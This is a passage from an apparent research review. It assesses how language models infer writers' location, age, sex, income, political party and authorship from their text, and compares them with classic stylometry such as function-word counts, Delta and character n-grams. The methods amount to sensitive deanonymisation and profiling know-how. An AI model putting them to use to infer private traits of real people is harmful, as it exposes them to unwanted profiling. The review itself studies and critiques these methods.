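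People also write different things to a chatbot than on a city forum, where they compare neighbourhoods and complain about their commute. They mostly ask a chatbot questions, and a question about tax law or pasta sauce needn't contain anything about the person asking. Even a chatbot that tries to get personal details out of people does not always succeed. In 224 simulated conversations, Staab and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4 steer the talk towards personal matters while another played a user told to reveal nothing private. The first copy then guessed the user's location, age and sex with an average accuracy of 59.2%.

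The last differences are in class balance and the format of the answer. Staab and colleagues' 91.5% for relationship status should be compared with a majority baseline, since a program that always chose the most common status would also get many of those labels right. To save computation, Neplenbroek and colleagues switched off Kimi's "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, whereas Staab and colleagues had asked for reasoning. This may explain some of Kimi's poor results, and running the same chats with thinking switched on would show how much.

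### Stereotype against evidence

A model can guess correctly by relying on a stereotype if the writer fits it. Lee used three exam answers about happiness for which age stereotypes would lead to wrong guesses, because the 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer and the 45-year-old wrote a joke about hockey tickets. In each session, a model had to match the answers to three labels, each giving an age and a gender, then report its confidence and name the clue it had used. Lee ran 1,075 usable sessions with six models.

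With no information about where the texts came from, Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of the answers correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. Guessing would score 33%. Grok 4.5 scored 35%, the older GPT-4o 25% and DeepSeek V4 23%, though the average confidence of these three models ranged from 73% to 88%. They usually attributed the teenager's answer to the 28-year-old woman, citing clues such as emotional maturity.

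The sessions repeat the same three texts, so each model in effect answered one question many times, and we can learn only a limited amount from these percentages. Fable 5 nearly always found the right matching, but someone guessing would find it one time in six and could then repeat it in every session. Guessing that a formal writer is older was also reasonable, since that may well be true of most writers. The models' confidence is better evidence of a fault. Across the sessions with labels to choose from, only Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak (0.12). Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong, so a user who trusted only their confident answers would have done worse than one who trusted all of them.

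Small changes to the instructions also changed the models' accuracy, which suggests that even the better models' estimates of the writers' ages were not firm. When Lee told the models, truthfully, that the answers came from a community-college biology exam, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Adding a sentence saying that writers adapt their style to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84%, but made no detectable difference to the three weakest models.

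After most sessions, Lee revealed the true ages and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, using "stereotype" or a related word in 68 of 114 and thanking the user at the start of 108. It was also the least accurate and most confident of the six models when it had no background information. Each session started afresh, so DeepSeek could not learn from its mistakes in earlier ones. Still, an articulate explanation of a bias, given after the model has seen the answer, is poor evidence that the model can avoid the bias or that the explanation describes what produced the guess.

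### Guessing with nothing to go on

Stereotypes are easiest to see when the text contains no evidence about the writer. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions with no explicit clue to who was asking, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" They asked the models for each writer's gender, race, socioeconomic status, location (urban or rural) and education level, with a short justification. They counted how often a model named a group when it could have said it did not know.

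GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 gave an answer almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Larger models were not consistently more cautious than smaller ones, so Panda and colleagues attributed the difference to training choices. Caution also varied by trait. Qwen2.5-72B rarely guessed race or gender, yet it assigned a level of education for over 95% of the questions. Developers may have trained models to be wary of guessing race and gender but not education.

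When the models did guess, they mostly chose male, white, urban, well off and well educated. One justification for the cruise question was that white people take more cruises. Kimi also answered "male" and "native speaker" too often in the PRISM test, which looks like the same tendency. Some of these guesses may usually be right, since most people who ask about cruises may well live in towns. But they rely on knowledge about a population, and the model would give the same answer whoever was asking.

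Panda and colleagues asked directly for a guess, so the guessing rates they measured partly reflect how closely a model follows instructions. The models guessed far less when an added instruction encouraged them to abstain. Abstaining is also the only correct answer in this test, so it measures a model's tendency to guess, not its skill. It is a useful companion to an accuracy test because a model that answers "male" for every text will be right about half the time on a balanced sample, and only its answers on neutral text reveal that it isn't using clues in the text.

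### Why some traits are easier than others

Location is easy to infer when people mention places, because a single clue can settle it. In one of Staab and colleagues' examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne, and GPT-4 identified the city. Models' training data covers many local customs, drinks and road junctions, and GPT-4 did better on labels that had sent the human readers to a search engine (difficulty 4) than on those that needed more reasoning (difficulty 3). Location is also a free-text answer with thousands of possibilities, so always guessing the most common place could not produce a score like 86.2%. However, many of the 381 forums were about particular cities and countries, which may have made the task easier. Neplenbroek and colleagues did not ask Kimi where people lived, so their test does not show how well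 location inference works on ordinary chats.

Guessing a writer's sex starts out easier because there are usually only two options. Topics and style both offer many weak clues, and people often mention a husband or wife. The results on balanced samples of tweets and dating essays show that models pick up many of these clues. The low score on PRISM suggests that a single chat often contains too few of them.

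People seldom mention their income, so a model usually has to infer it from something else, such as their job. Language models are reasonably good at this when they know the job. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 census records of New York residents born abroad, with details such as occupation, area and marital status, and it predicted their income band almost as well as a classifier trained on such records. With a Reddit comment, though, the model often has to guess the job too, and any error in that guess carries over to the income estimate. Income was also hard for the human readers, who were less than "quite certain" about 13 of their 53 income labels (about 25%), compared with 10% of labels overall.

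Income and education also come in ordered bands, so a near miss counts as wrong. GPT-4 often chose "low income" for people labelled as having none, and allowing it a second guess raised its income score from 62.5% to 87%. Education has similar borderline cases, such as a student about to graduate. Education scores vary more than those of any other trait in the table, from 79% on dating essays to 33% on chats. The studies also divided education into different categories, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the list of options.

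Kimi beat its baseline by the widest margin on English proficiency. A model can judge proficiency directly from a message written in English, whereas it can infer age and income only if they leave some trace in what the person writes about.

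## Comparing the model with simple word-count methods

A program that counts words is harder to beat than always guessing the most common answer. Researchers were using such counts to guess authors, ages and sexes decades before large language models existed. If the counts do as well as the model on the same texts, the model's score shows that the texts contain clues about the writer, but not that the model found anything the counts missed.

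### Counting words, from 1963 to 2012

The *Federalist Papers* are essays from 1787 and 1788 in support of the proposed US constitution. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison are the two candidates for the authorship of twelve disputed essays. In 1963 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace tried to determine which man wrote each one, mainly by counting function words. Both men had written about the same subject in the same formal manner, so topic did little to distinguish them.

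One of the most useful words was "upon", which Hamilton used far more often than Madison. Suppose, in round figures, that Hamilton used it 3 times per 1,000 words and Madison 0.2 times. A 2,000-word essay should then contain about 6 from Hamilton or 0.4 from Madison. If the word turns up at random at each man's usual rate (a Poisson distribution), the chance of finding none is e^−6, or 0.0025, for Hamilton and e^−0.4, or 0.67, for Madison. Starting from even odds, the update is an addition:

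log-odds for Madison = 0 + log(0.67 / 0.0025) ≈ 5.6

That is about 270 to 1. A single "upon" would cut the odds to 18 to 1, two would leave them nearly even, and three would favour Hamilton by about 12 to 1. Each further function word adds the logarithm of its own likelihood ratio to the log odds, assuming the words vary independently. Mosteller and Wallace also tried a distribution that allows for writers using a word in clumps, which gives less extreme odds. They concluded that Madison had very probably written all twelve.

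John Burrows's *Delta*, from 2002, handles any number of candidate authors. It gives each of the most frequent words a z-score, which is the word's rate in a text minus its average rate in the whole collection, divided by the standard deviation. Delta is the average absolute difference between two texts' z-scores (Mikros, 2025, *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*). Suppose three words have z-scores of 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2 in a disputed text, 0.8, −0.7 and 0.5 in author A's work, and −0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in author B's. Delta is 0.23 for A and 0.93 for B, so A is the better match. Real applications use many more words, mostly function words, which people choose without thinking and find hard to disguise.

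*Character n-grams* are runs of n neighbouring characters. *CHiPS* (2026), a study of Romanian texts, uses the example "stil", which contains "st", "ti", "il", "sti", "til" and "stil". These runs capture spelling, word endings and punctuation. *TF-IDF* weighting favours runs that are frequent in one text but rare in the collection. A linear classifier then learns a weight for each run and each author, adds up the weighted values and picks the author with the highest total. In the Romanian test, this method identified the correct author out of ten every time, while always guessing the most common author scored 15.5%.

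Age and sex are harder to infer because the groups overlap in their word use. In the texts studied in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), articles such as "the" made up 8.5% of men's words and 8.0% of women's. In a 500-word text, that is a difference of two or three words, less than the variation expected by chance. A classifier therefore needs many such differences, and preferably a lot of text.

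In 2006, Schler and colleagues used style features and content words together to predict bloggers' sex and age. Their collection of blogs, still in use, contains 681,000 posts by 19,320 people, according to *PersonalBench* (2026). Their classifier identified the blogger's sex correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It chose the correct one of three age bands about 76% of the time, compared with about 43% for always choosing the largest band.

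In 2012 Narayanan and colleagues tried to identify which of 100,000 blogs a text came from, using stylistic features such as function words and grammar. Their program's top guess was right about 20% of the time, compared with once in 100,000 for a random guess. When the program could abstain if its confidence was low, precision rose above 80% and recall fell by half. So large-scale author identification, at least within one collection of blogs, predates language models.

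### What a fair comparison needs

The language model and the word-count method have to be given the same texts and scored on the same labels. They should also have the same amount of text per writer, because length has a large effect. *GerAV*, by Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues (2026), tested methods on *authorship verification*, the task of deciding whether two texts share an author, using German texts. The F1 of the comparison methods rose from about 0.78 at 25 words to almost 1.0 at 900 words. Comparing a word counter given a whole blog with a chatbot given one message would mostly measure the effect of length.

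Training is harder to equalise. A classifier trained on 500 articles by each candidate has an advantage over a language model that only receives a question. But an untrained word counter is a weak baseline, since the method consists mostly of learning which words matter. A tester should train the baseline properly and report how many labelled examples it used. The choice of features also matters. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for measures of style, got its best results by combining runs of three to five characters with single words, word pairs and parts of speech.

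If the claim is about style, the tester also has to control for topic. A classifier may treat two posts about sourdough as similar because both contain the word "starter". One remedy is to pair only texts on different topics, whether or not they share an author. Kiefer and colleagues sorted Reddit forums into 14 topic groups and found that F1 was on average 0.06 lower for pairs from different groups than for pairs from the same group.

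Removing the content words does not fully solve this. *One-Shot Style Transfer LLM Log-Probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which several supposedly topic-neutral features varied with topic. For example, a person will use "I" more in a diary than in a manual. The occasion also affects style, as Lee's formal 17-year-old showed.

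### Asking a model who wrote a text

*Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with older methods on the Schler blogs. Given a post and ten candidate bloggers, TF-IDF identified the right one 20% of the time and BERT, a small language model from 2018, 50%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 37% with a plain question and 87% when the instructions named linguistic features to consider. On emails with 20 candidates, TF-IDF scored 8%, BERT 45%, and GPT-4 Turbo 80% with the instructions that named features.

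This was early but not strong evidence that a prompted model could beat word counts. The 87% is 26 correct answers out of 30, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70 to 95%. The researchers had not trained BERT for the task, and TF-IDF scored only twice what guessing would give, which suggests that it had little data to learn from.

The benefit of the longer instructions has not held up well either. In *Sui Generis* (2024), a test on Latin authors, explicit guidance about linguistic and historical features made most models perform worse. When Kiefer and colleagues tested GPT-5 on German posts, it also did better with a short question than with the longer instructions.

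Their study is a better-matched comparison. It has over 400,000 pairs of texts, half of which pair two texts by the same author, and no author appears in both the training and the test data. The best method was Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, which averaged an F1 of 0.83 after *fine-tuning* (further training) on labelled pairs. The best of the older methods and style models, a multilingual neural network, scored 0.74. That network had not trained on German, though the researchers used German pairs to set its cut-off between "same" and "different".

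The best of the four small models prompted without training had an F1 score of 0.66. That is no better than answering "same author" every time, which gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Another, Qwen 2.5, scored 0.04, so it almost never correctly recognised a same-author pair.

GPT-5 did much better. On a sample of 480 pairs, its F1 was 0.08 below the fine-tuned Gemma's, but its accuracy was only 0.03 lower, a difference of about 15 pairs. The larger gap in F1 suggests that GPT-5 missed more same-author pairs. Huang and colleagues also found that models tended to answer "different authors" unless the test was balanced. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) similarly reports that GPT-4.1 kept finding large differences in style between formal news articles. Testers should therefore report errors on same-author and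 different-author pairs separately.

Zhang and Zhang then gave GPT-4.1 measurements of each text, such as average sentence length and the number of different words. With 500 earlier articles by one journalist for comparison, its F1 for recognising that journalist's work rose from 0.68 to 0.83. With three possible journalists, it rose from 0.20 to 0.60. The vocabulary measurements alone gave 0.73 for one journalist, compared with 0.68 without any measurements. So a model can benefit from such measurements even when it has the full text. But Zhang and Zhang did not train an ordinary classifier on the same measurements, which could have shown whether GPT-4.1 contributed anything beyond them.

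### Scoring texts by the model's own probabilities

Language models are trained to assign probabilities to text, but asking a model a question in words makes little direct use of that training. Miralles-González and colleagues used the probabilities instead. They had a model rewrite each text in a neutral style, then measured how probable the original wording was, given the neutral version and one example pairing another text with its own neutral version. The neutral version supplies the content, so if the example makes the original wording more probable, the two texts are probably similar in style.

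They compared this with two ways of prompting a model and with neural networks that they or other researchers had already trained to place texts by the same author close together. The table gives F1 scores for verification. The middle column covers Reddit tasks from 2023 and 2024 without topic control, and the last column covers the hardest topic-controlled tasks from the same years.

| Method | Average of 11 tests | Topics vary (2023, 2024) | Topic controlled (2023, 2024) |
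|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from a 24-billion-parameter model | 74.9 | 77.8, 84.4 | 68.3, 68.7 |
| STAR, a network trained on authorship | 70.2 | 79.5, 79.8 | 59.8, 58.0 |
| Multilingual network trained on authorship | 63.9 | 81.4, 81.7 | 52.0, 49.8 |
| PromptAV, a prompting method | 57.3 | 67.2, 61.6 | 54.2, 53.6 |
| Huang and colleagues' longer instructions | 30.1 | 11.8, 9.3 | 34.4, 35.2 |

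In 2023, the multilingual network scored highest of the five methods when topics varied, but it was only about as accurate as guessing when they did not. Testing it only on the easier task, with varied topics, would have made it seem excellent at recognizing style. The probability method also lost accuracy when topics did not vary, but less than the network did.

Both prompting methods used a Mistral model of the same size as the Mistral model that supplied the probabilities. With the longer instructions, the prompted model did worse than chance. A model's predictions can evidently contain information about authorship that is missing from its answers, so a poor score on a direct question is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

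The method still needed 2,000 labelled pairs from the task to set the cut-off, and the version in the table also needed ten comparison texts from the same source. The researchers included no word-count baseline, so the table shows that probabilities beat prompting, but not by how much they would beat character n-grams.

In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model from scratch for each of eight novelists, including Jane Austen and Mark Twain. Each model learned from about 643,000 tokens of one author's books. The researchers then measured how well all eight models predicted a book held back from training. In all ten repetitions, the author's own model predicted the book best, so the method identified the right author 100% of the time.

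The researchers repeated the training with parts of the text blanked out. Models reliably separated six of the eight authors from the rest with only content words, five with only function words, and three with only the sequence of parts of speech. Content and style therefore both helped to identify authors, but neither worked as well alone as the full text.

A perfect score is less surprising with whole novels by eight famous writers than it would be with tweets. Stropkay and colleagues also attributed the fifteenth *Oz* book to Ruth Plumly Thompson, whose name was not on the original cover. But José Binongo had reached the same conclusion in 2003 by counting function words.

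### Comparisons on age, sex and country

Matched comparisons of traits are rarer. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, turned Reddit comments into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a small language model produces to summarise a text, and trained simple classifiers on them. The classifiers' macro F1 exceeded that of always guessing the most common answer by 0.25 for both sex and being in the United States, 0.24 for being under 25, and 0.20 to 0.23 for four personality traits.

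These gains are smaller than they look. With two groups of equal size, always giving one answer has a macro F1 of 0.33, because it scores 0.67 on one group and 0 on the other. A rise of 0.25 over that score gives about 0.58, a modest improvement on random guessing, which scores about 0.50. Agarwalla and Sayer also chose forums where early trials had shown promising results. Without a classifier trained on word counts from the same comments, we cannot tell whether the embeddings helped.

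*Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) compared GPT-5 with M3, an older system built to infer the age and sex of social media users. Both systems used the same names, profile descriptions and profile pictures. GPT-5 was more accurate on both age and sex, and chose the right one of three age groups 66% of the time. A first name or a photograph is much stronger evidence of someone's sex than how often they use "the", so we learn little from this result about inference from posts.

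For posts alone, the closest comparison is still the one on PAN tweets. GPT-4 led by eight percentage points on the writer's sex, which is enough to suggest a real advantage even though the samples differed. The 2006 blog classifier's 80% for sex is far above the 58.6% that Kimi K2.6 reached on single chats in 2026. This doesn't show that word counts are better than Kimi, because the bloggers had written about 35 posts each, often about their own lives, and the classifier had thousands of labelled examples. Settling the question would require training a good n-gram classifier on one part of a collection such as PRISM and testing it on the same conversations as Kimi.

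### Accuracy, training data and world knowledge

A language model may outperform a word-count method because it interprets the clues in a text more accurately, needs no labelled examples, or has information about the world that is not in the texts used to train the word-count method. These advantages matter in different situations, and a single score combines them.

*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on accuracy, comparing 47 neural models with three simple methods in ten languages. None of the methods was trained on the benchmark's authors. Given a text, each method had to find another by the same author among 21,808 candidates. The best neural model had a correct text among its top five results for 25.8% of queries, compared with 19.7% for TF-IDF on character n-grams. The gap was much wider in English, where the best model scored 27.0% and TF-IDF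 14.6%. This suggests that the neural models pick up something that overlapping strings of letters miss, though it may be topic as well as style.

*AuthBench* also reports verification error rates at the cut-off where false matches and missed matches are equally common. The lowest error rate was 7.6% for a language model and 21.3% for a simple method. These figures probably make all the tested methods look better than they are. If we pair texts from the whole collection at random, about 87% of the pairs are in two different languages, and a method can tell a Hindi writer from a German one without any knowledge of style.

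In the German test, Kiefer and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on progressively fewer labelled pairs. Its F1 was 0.83 with 80,000 pairs, 0.79 with 10,000, 0.71 with 5,000 and 0.52 with 2,500. GPT-5, with no labelled pairs, probably had an F1 of around 0.75. On that rough comparison, someone would need between 5,000 and 10,000 labelled pairs to train a model that outperforms GPT-5. Trained methods also do worse in a language they weren't trained on. Gemma scored 0.70 on German tweets when fine-tuned on English ones, compared with 0.82 when fine-tuned on German.

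World knowledge matters most for traits such as location. A word-count classifier can connect "hook turn" with Melbourne only if people from Melbourne mention hook turns in its training texts. GPT-4 could make the connection from its general training data. For authorship, a similar advantage may just be memory of a well-known writer's published work. Researchers could isolate the effect of world knowledge by replacing place names and other rare references with neutral words and measuring how much of the model's lead remains.

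### Where counting still matches or wins

Simple methods do best with long texts, few candidates and plenty of labelled writing by each. One example is the perfect score in Romanian. Another comes from *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), where the classes included language models imitating human authors. Classifiers were 86.7% accurate when trained on plain word counts, 86.8% on TF-IDF and 86.5% on neural style embeddings. In the German test, most of the methods compared were almost level at about 1,000 words, which suggests that being better at detecting clues is less of an advantage when a text contains many of them.

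Small training sets can also favour counting words over training a neural network. *Trends and Challenges in Authorship Analysis* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, beat n-grams on large collections but not on small ones. In *AuthBench*, TF-IDF narrowly beat all the neural models in Arabic, scoring 25.4% against the runner-up's 25.2%. A claim about a language model's performance therefore needs evidence that the model beats a word-count method on the same language, text length and task.

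### A high score without a picture of the writer

The Romanian classifier identified every author using only weights for strings of letters. Stropkay and colleagues' eight models also had a perfect score. Each model was trained on only one novelist, so none needed to represent who was writing. The researchers identified the authors by comparing penalties across the models.

Even a method's errors can suggest that it has inferred something about the writer. Lee describes a 2025 study of social media authorship in which Wyss and Overdorf removed the true author from the candidates. The classifier then tended to choose someone from the same demographic group. It may have estimated the writer's group, but it could have made the same error just by matching topics and turns of phrase that people in the group may share.

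A language model that beats a well-trained baseline on the same texts uses the clues better or has clues the baseline lacks. It might estimate that the writer is, say, a nurse in her fifties, or it might rely on many separate links between words, as T5 largely did with British spellings. Telling these two methods apart requires evidence from inside the model. Probes and other internal tests also need simple baselines, because a probe may detect little more than which words are in the text.

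## Inferring a person's politics from everyday posts

Someone who argues for lower taxes online reveals a stance on taxes, and perhaps a party. Inferring a party from the same person's posts about cars or films is harder, and can work only if people who share a party also share other interests and ways of talking. The task differs from scoring the ideology of a manifesto or a speech, whose writer sets out to express political views. Many people prefer to keep their politics private, and European data-protection law treats political opinions as sensitive.

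Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026; not the Lee who ran the exam-answer test) ran the most detailed test so far in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*. GPT-4o sorted Reddit users into Republicans and Democrats with an F1 of 0.799, using only their posts from outside political forums. That figure depends heavily on who the users were, which posts counted as non-political and how the researchers combined the model's guesses.

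### Two groups of partisans

Debate.org was a website where two people argued for and against a proposition. Users could state their party on their profiles. Lee and colleagues studied 1,776 declared Republicans and 1,735 declared Democrats, who had posted 22,265 arguments. The person who started a debate filed it under one of 23 topics, such as religion or music. The researchers treated "Politics" as political and the other 22 topics as general.

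Reddit profiles don't state a party, so the researchers used two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats. They kept people whose comments there had received more upvotes than downvotes on average. They drew 1,000 of these people from each forum and labelled them Republican or Democratic accordingly. They then collected up to 100 recent comments by each person and discarded any from the two partisan forums. Because most comments were very short, they joined everything a person had written in one forum into a single text. This left 45,960 texts by 1,992 people. GPT-4o sorted the forums into the same 23 topics using their descriptions.

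To check the Reddit labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments, half from each partisan forum, and guessed each writer's party. They were right 85% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 92% of the time. But the comments came from the same two forums that supplied the labels, and nobody asked the users how they vote. The check therefore shows only that people who are popular in r/Conservative usually sound Republican when they post there.

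### From one guess per text to one per user

Lee and colleagues gave the models one text at a time. The models were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Each had to answer "Republican" or "Democratic" and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers then tried three rules for turning a user's guesses into one answer. An invented user with four texts shows how the rules can disagree:

| Topic of the forum | Guess | Confidence |
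|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Democratic | 1 |
| Dogs | Democratic | 2 |
| Films | Democratic | 1 |
| Motorcycles | Republican | 5 |

A *majority vote* ignores confidence and gives "Democratic", three to one. The *maximum-confidence* rule keeps only the texts with the user's highest confidence score and takes a vote among those. Here that leaves only the motorcycle text, so the answer is "Republican". The *confidence-weighted average* counts each Republican guess as 1 and each Democratic guess as 0, weighted by confidence:

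5 / (1 + 2 + 1 + 5) ≈ 0.56

The average rounds up to 1, or "Republican". Two more Democratic guesses with a confidence of 1 would lower it to 5/11, or 0.45, and change the answer to "Democratic". The maximum-confidence rule would still give "Republican".

Confidence is useful only if confident guesses are more often right. In the exam-answer test, most models' confidence was useless or misleading. Here it was informative, since GPT-4o's F1 was around 0.5 for the texts with its lowest confidence and above 0.8 for those with its highest. A text attacking a tax plan probably gives the model better reason to be confident than one about a recipe.

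### Scores for single texts and for users

All scores are macro F1, for which random guessing gives about 0.5. In Lee and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-4o, given a single text, scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, while the best classifiers they trained scored 0.612 and 0.579. However, the classifiers' scores cover only general texts, while GPT-4o's also include political ones. The table compares them on the same texts.

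| Single-text F1 | Debate.org, all | Debate.org, general | Reddit, all | Reddit, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.647 | 0.619 | 0.624 | 0.606 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.619 | 0.595 | 0.534 | 0.520 |
| Best trained classifier | 0.615 | 0.612 | 0.585 | 0.579 |

GPT-4o led by 0.03 to 0.04 in three of the four columns and by an insignificant 0.007 on general Debate.org texts. On Reddit, Llama did worse than the trained classifier. However, the classifiers were trained on four fifths of the labelled texts, while the language models were given none from either site.

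The Debate.org comparison may also understate GPT-4o's advantage. Some users had posted far more than others, so the researchers repeated the test with at most ten texts per person. The best classifier's F1 on all texts fell from 0.615 to 0.572, while GPT-4o's rose slightly to 0.659. Part of the classifier's original score probably came from recognising busy users whose other arguments were in its training data. (It also had fewer texts to learn from in the repeat, which could explain some of the drop.)

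Combining guesses across a user's texts helped much more than switching from a trained classifier to GPT-4o. With the maximum-confidence rule, GPT-4o's F1 on general texts rose from 0.619 per text to 0.685 per user on Debate.org, and from 0.606 to 0.799 on Reddit.

GPT-4o's score per Reddit user fell to 0.689 in the direct comparison with trained classifiers, the best of which scored 0.619. Each round of that comparison tested only a fifth of the data, so GPT-4o probably had fewer texts per user. The comparison was also uneven because GPT-4o's confidence scores could be used, while the classifiers were limited to a majority vote. Lee and colleagues wrote that such models "do not generate confidence scores", but two of the methods they trained, logistic regression and naive Bayes, produce a probability for each answer that could have been used the same way. With a majority vote, GPT-4o scored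 0.642, only 0.023 ahead of the best classifier.

### Political content in non-political forums

Some of the "general" Reddit texts came from openly political subreddits. GPT-4o had classified r/climateskeptics as science, r/AskLibertarians as philosophy and r/MarchAgainstNazis as society. The researchers also selected their users in September 2024, less than two months before a US presidential election, when politics was probably common in all sorts of forums.

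Even in ordinary times, much political talk takes place outside political forums. Rajadesingan, Budak and Resnick (2021), in *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)*, examined 2.8 billion Reddit comments from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that 49% of political discussion was in forums where less than a quarter of the comments were political. This is a bigger problem under the maximum-confidence rule, which used on average only 2.4 of each user's 21 general texts, and those may well have been the most political ones.

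Lee and colleagues therefore tried to remove political texts that had been filed under other topics. They trained a classifier on texts from half of the users to distinguish those filed under "Politics" from the rest, then removed every general text by the other users that it classified as political. GPT-4o's F1 per Reddit user fell from 0.799 to 0.722, still about three quarters of its original lead over random guessing. Its F1 on single texts fell from 0.606 to 0.578. On Debate.org, its F1 per user barely changed, from 0.685 to 0.670.

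The Reddit filter had a macro F1 of only 0.67, so it probably missed some political texts. It had also learned to recognise texts from political forums rather than political comments themselves. Rajadesingan and colleagues corrected the same problem in their classifier using human ratings of 10,000 comments. The Reddit filter had no similar correction, so the 0.722 score probably still overstates how well a person's politics can be inferred from non-political writing.

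The filtered test also shows why the choice of rule matters. If a model were right about 58% of the time on each text and its mistakes were independent, a majority vote over 21 texts would be right about 77% of the time. In the filtered Reddit test, a majority vote raised GPT-4o's F1 only from 0.578 to 0.613. Filtering left fewer than 21 texts per user, and the mistakes were probably not independent. A model that finds no clue may fall back on the same party each time, so a vote over twenty such guesses reflects the model's default rather than the writer's politics. The maximum-confidence rule discards most of these guesses, which may be why it did much better.

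### Topics and words that carry the signal

Topics close to politics revealed the most about a user's politics. On Debate.org, GPT-4o's per-user F1 was 0.750 for arguments about politics, 0.742 for religion, 0.698 for science and 0.687 for health. Sport, music, fashion and films revealed much less. The order of the topics was similar on Reddit and for Llama, so the pattern isn't specific to one model or website.

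Lee and colleagues looked for what the revealing topics had in common. They used embeddings to measure how similar each topic's texts were to political texts. They also measured how much its users overlapped with those who debated politics, by dividing the number of people active in both by the number active in either. On Debate.org, GPT-4o's F1 correlated with text similarity at 0.57 and with user overlap at 0.63. People who often argue about politics may use political vocabulary in other discussions too. But the two measures are related to each other, and a correlation across 22 topics cannot separate their effects.

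The researchers scored each word by averaging GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts that contained it. Neutral words such as "car" and "space" scored low. "Climate" scored high in science, "Tesla" in discussions of cars and "Taylor Swift" in discussions of music. Democrats used "Taylor Swift" much more than Republicans did, so the name alone was a clue. Both parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so the clue must have been what people said about them.

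This method finds words that appear in revealing texts, but GPT-4o did not necessarily rely on those words. A post that mentions Tesla may also complain about Elon Musk. To test the word itself, a researcher could replace "Tesla" with "Toyota", leave the rest of the post unchanged and see whether the guess changes.

Older work found weak political signals in words unrelated to parties or policies. For *Beyond Binary Labels* (2017), Preoţiuc-Pietro, Liu and colleagues collected tweets from 3,539 Americans who had placed themselves on a seven-point scale from very conservative to very liberal. Very conservative people wrote more about God, prayer and family. Very liberal people used more adverbs and more words expressing anxiety, and moderate liberals swore more than moderate conservatives. The comparisons controlled for age and sex, but the correlations were all below 0.25, so you can't infer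 much about one person from a single word of this kind.

### From active partisans to ordinary users

The users Lee and colleagues studied had either declared a party on a debating website or won approval in a partisan forum, which makes them easier to classify than most people. *Party Prediction for Twitter* lists earlier methods with accuracies from 66% to 97%, and notes that the task's difficulty depends partly on which users are chosen.

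Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, trained the same kind of classifier on three groups of Twitter users. It was 91% accurate for politicians, 84% for people who stated their politics in their profiles and 68% for people who only sometimes tweeted about politics. Always answering "Democrat" would have been 60% accurate for the last group. Even that group was more political than average, since only about 3% of 10,000 randomly chosen users had tweeted enough about politics for human readers to agree on a label. Classifiers trained on one group and tested on another were between 54% and 72% accurate.

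The labels for that last group were readers' guesses, but Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues found the same pattern using people's own descriptions of their politics. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen liberal as more liberal than a randomly chosen conservative (random guessing scores 0.5). Using political words, their classifier scored 0.97 on people who followed several politicians from one side and none from the other. It scored 0.79 when separating very liberal from very conservative people, and only 0.59 when separating moderate liberals from moderate conservatives. A current language model would probably beat these scores, but moderates are likely to remain the hardest to classify.

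The Reddit labels may also partly reflect the culture of two forums, in which case GPT-4o was recognising the sort of person who is popular in r/Conservative rather than Republicans in general. The Debate.org labels avoid this problem because users chose them. But those debates date from 2018 or earlier, and researchers had published them with the party labels, so GPT-4o may have seen both in training. It did worse per user on Debate.org than on Reddit, which at least suggests that memorisation did not help much.

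Lee and colleagues also gave the models only two possible answers, so an independent or someone from another country would still have been labelled a Republican or a Democrat. The task gets harder with more parties, and *Does Twitter know your political views?* reports that its classifier recognised the less common Polish parties less well.

Both of Lee and colleagues' models date from 2024, and there seems to be no repeat of the test with 2026 models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest newer evidence, from ordinary chatbot use. In that study, 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, making about 90 queries each, and two models then described each student's politics from the conversations. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%.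 The models often declined to guess, so the remaining cases were not all mistakes. "Somewhat accurate" is also a lenient standard, particularly for a paragraph-long description, which can include hedges.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, compared models' guesses from public Twitter accounts with the politics that 1,384 people had reported in a survey. The categories were liberal, moderate and conservative, and "moderate" covered three of the survey's five answers, everything except the two that said "strongly". GPT-4o was right for more than half of the people, and the newer o3 for less than half. Both inferred politics less accurately than age, gender or social class. Always guessing "moderate" might have been at least as accurate as the models, since the category was so broad.

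## Measuring the ideology and stance of political texts

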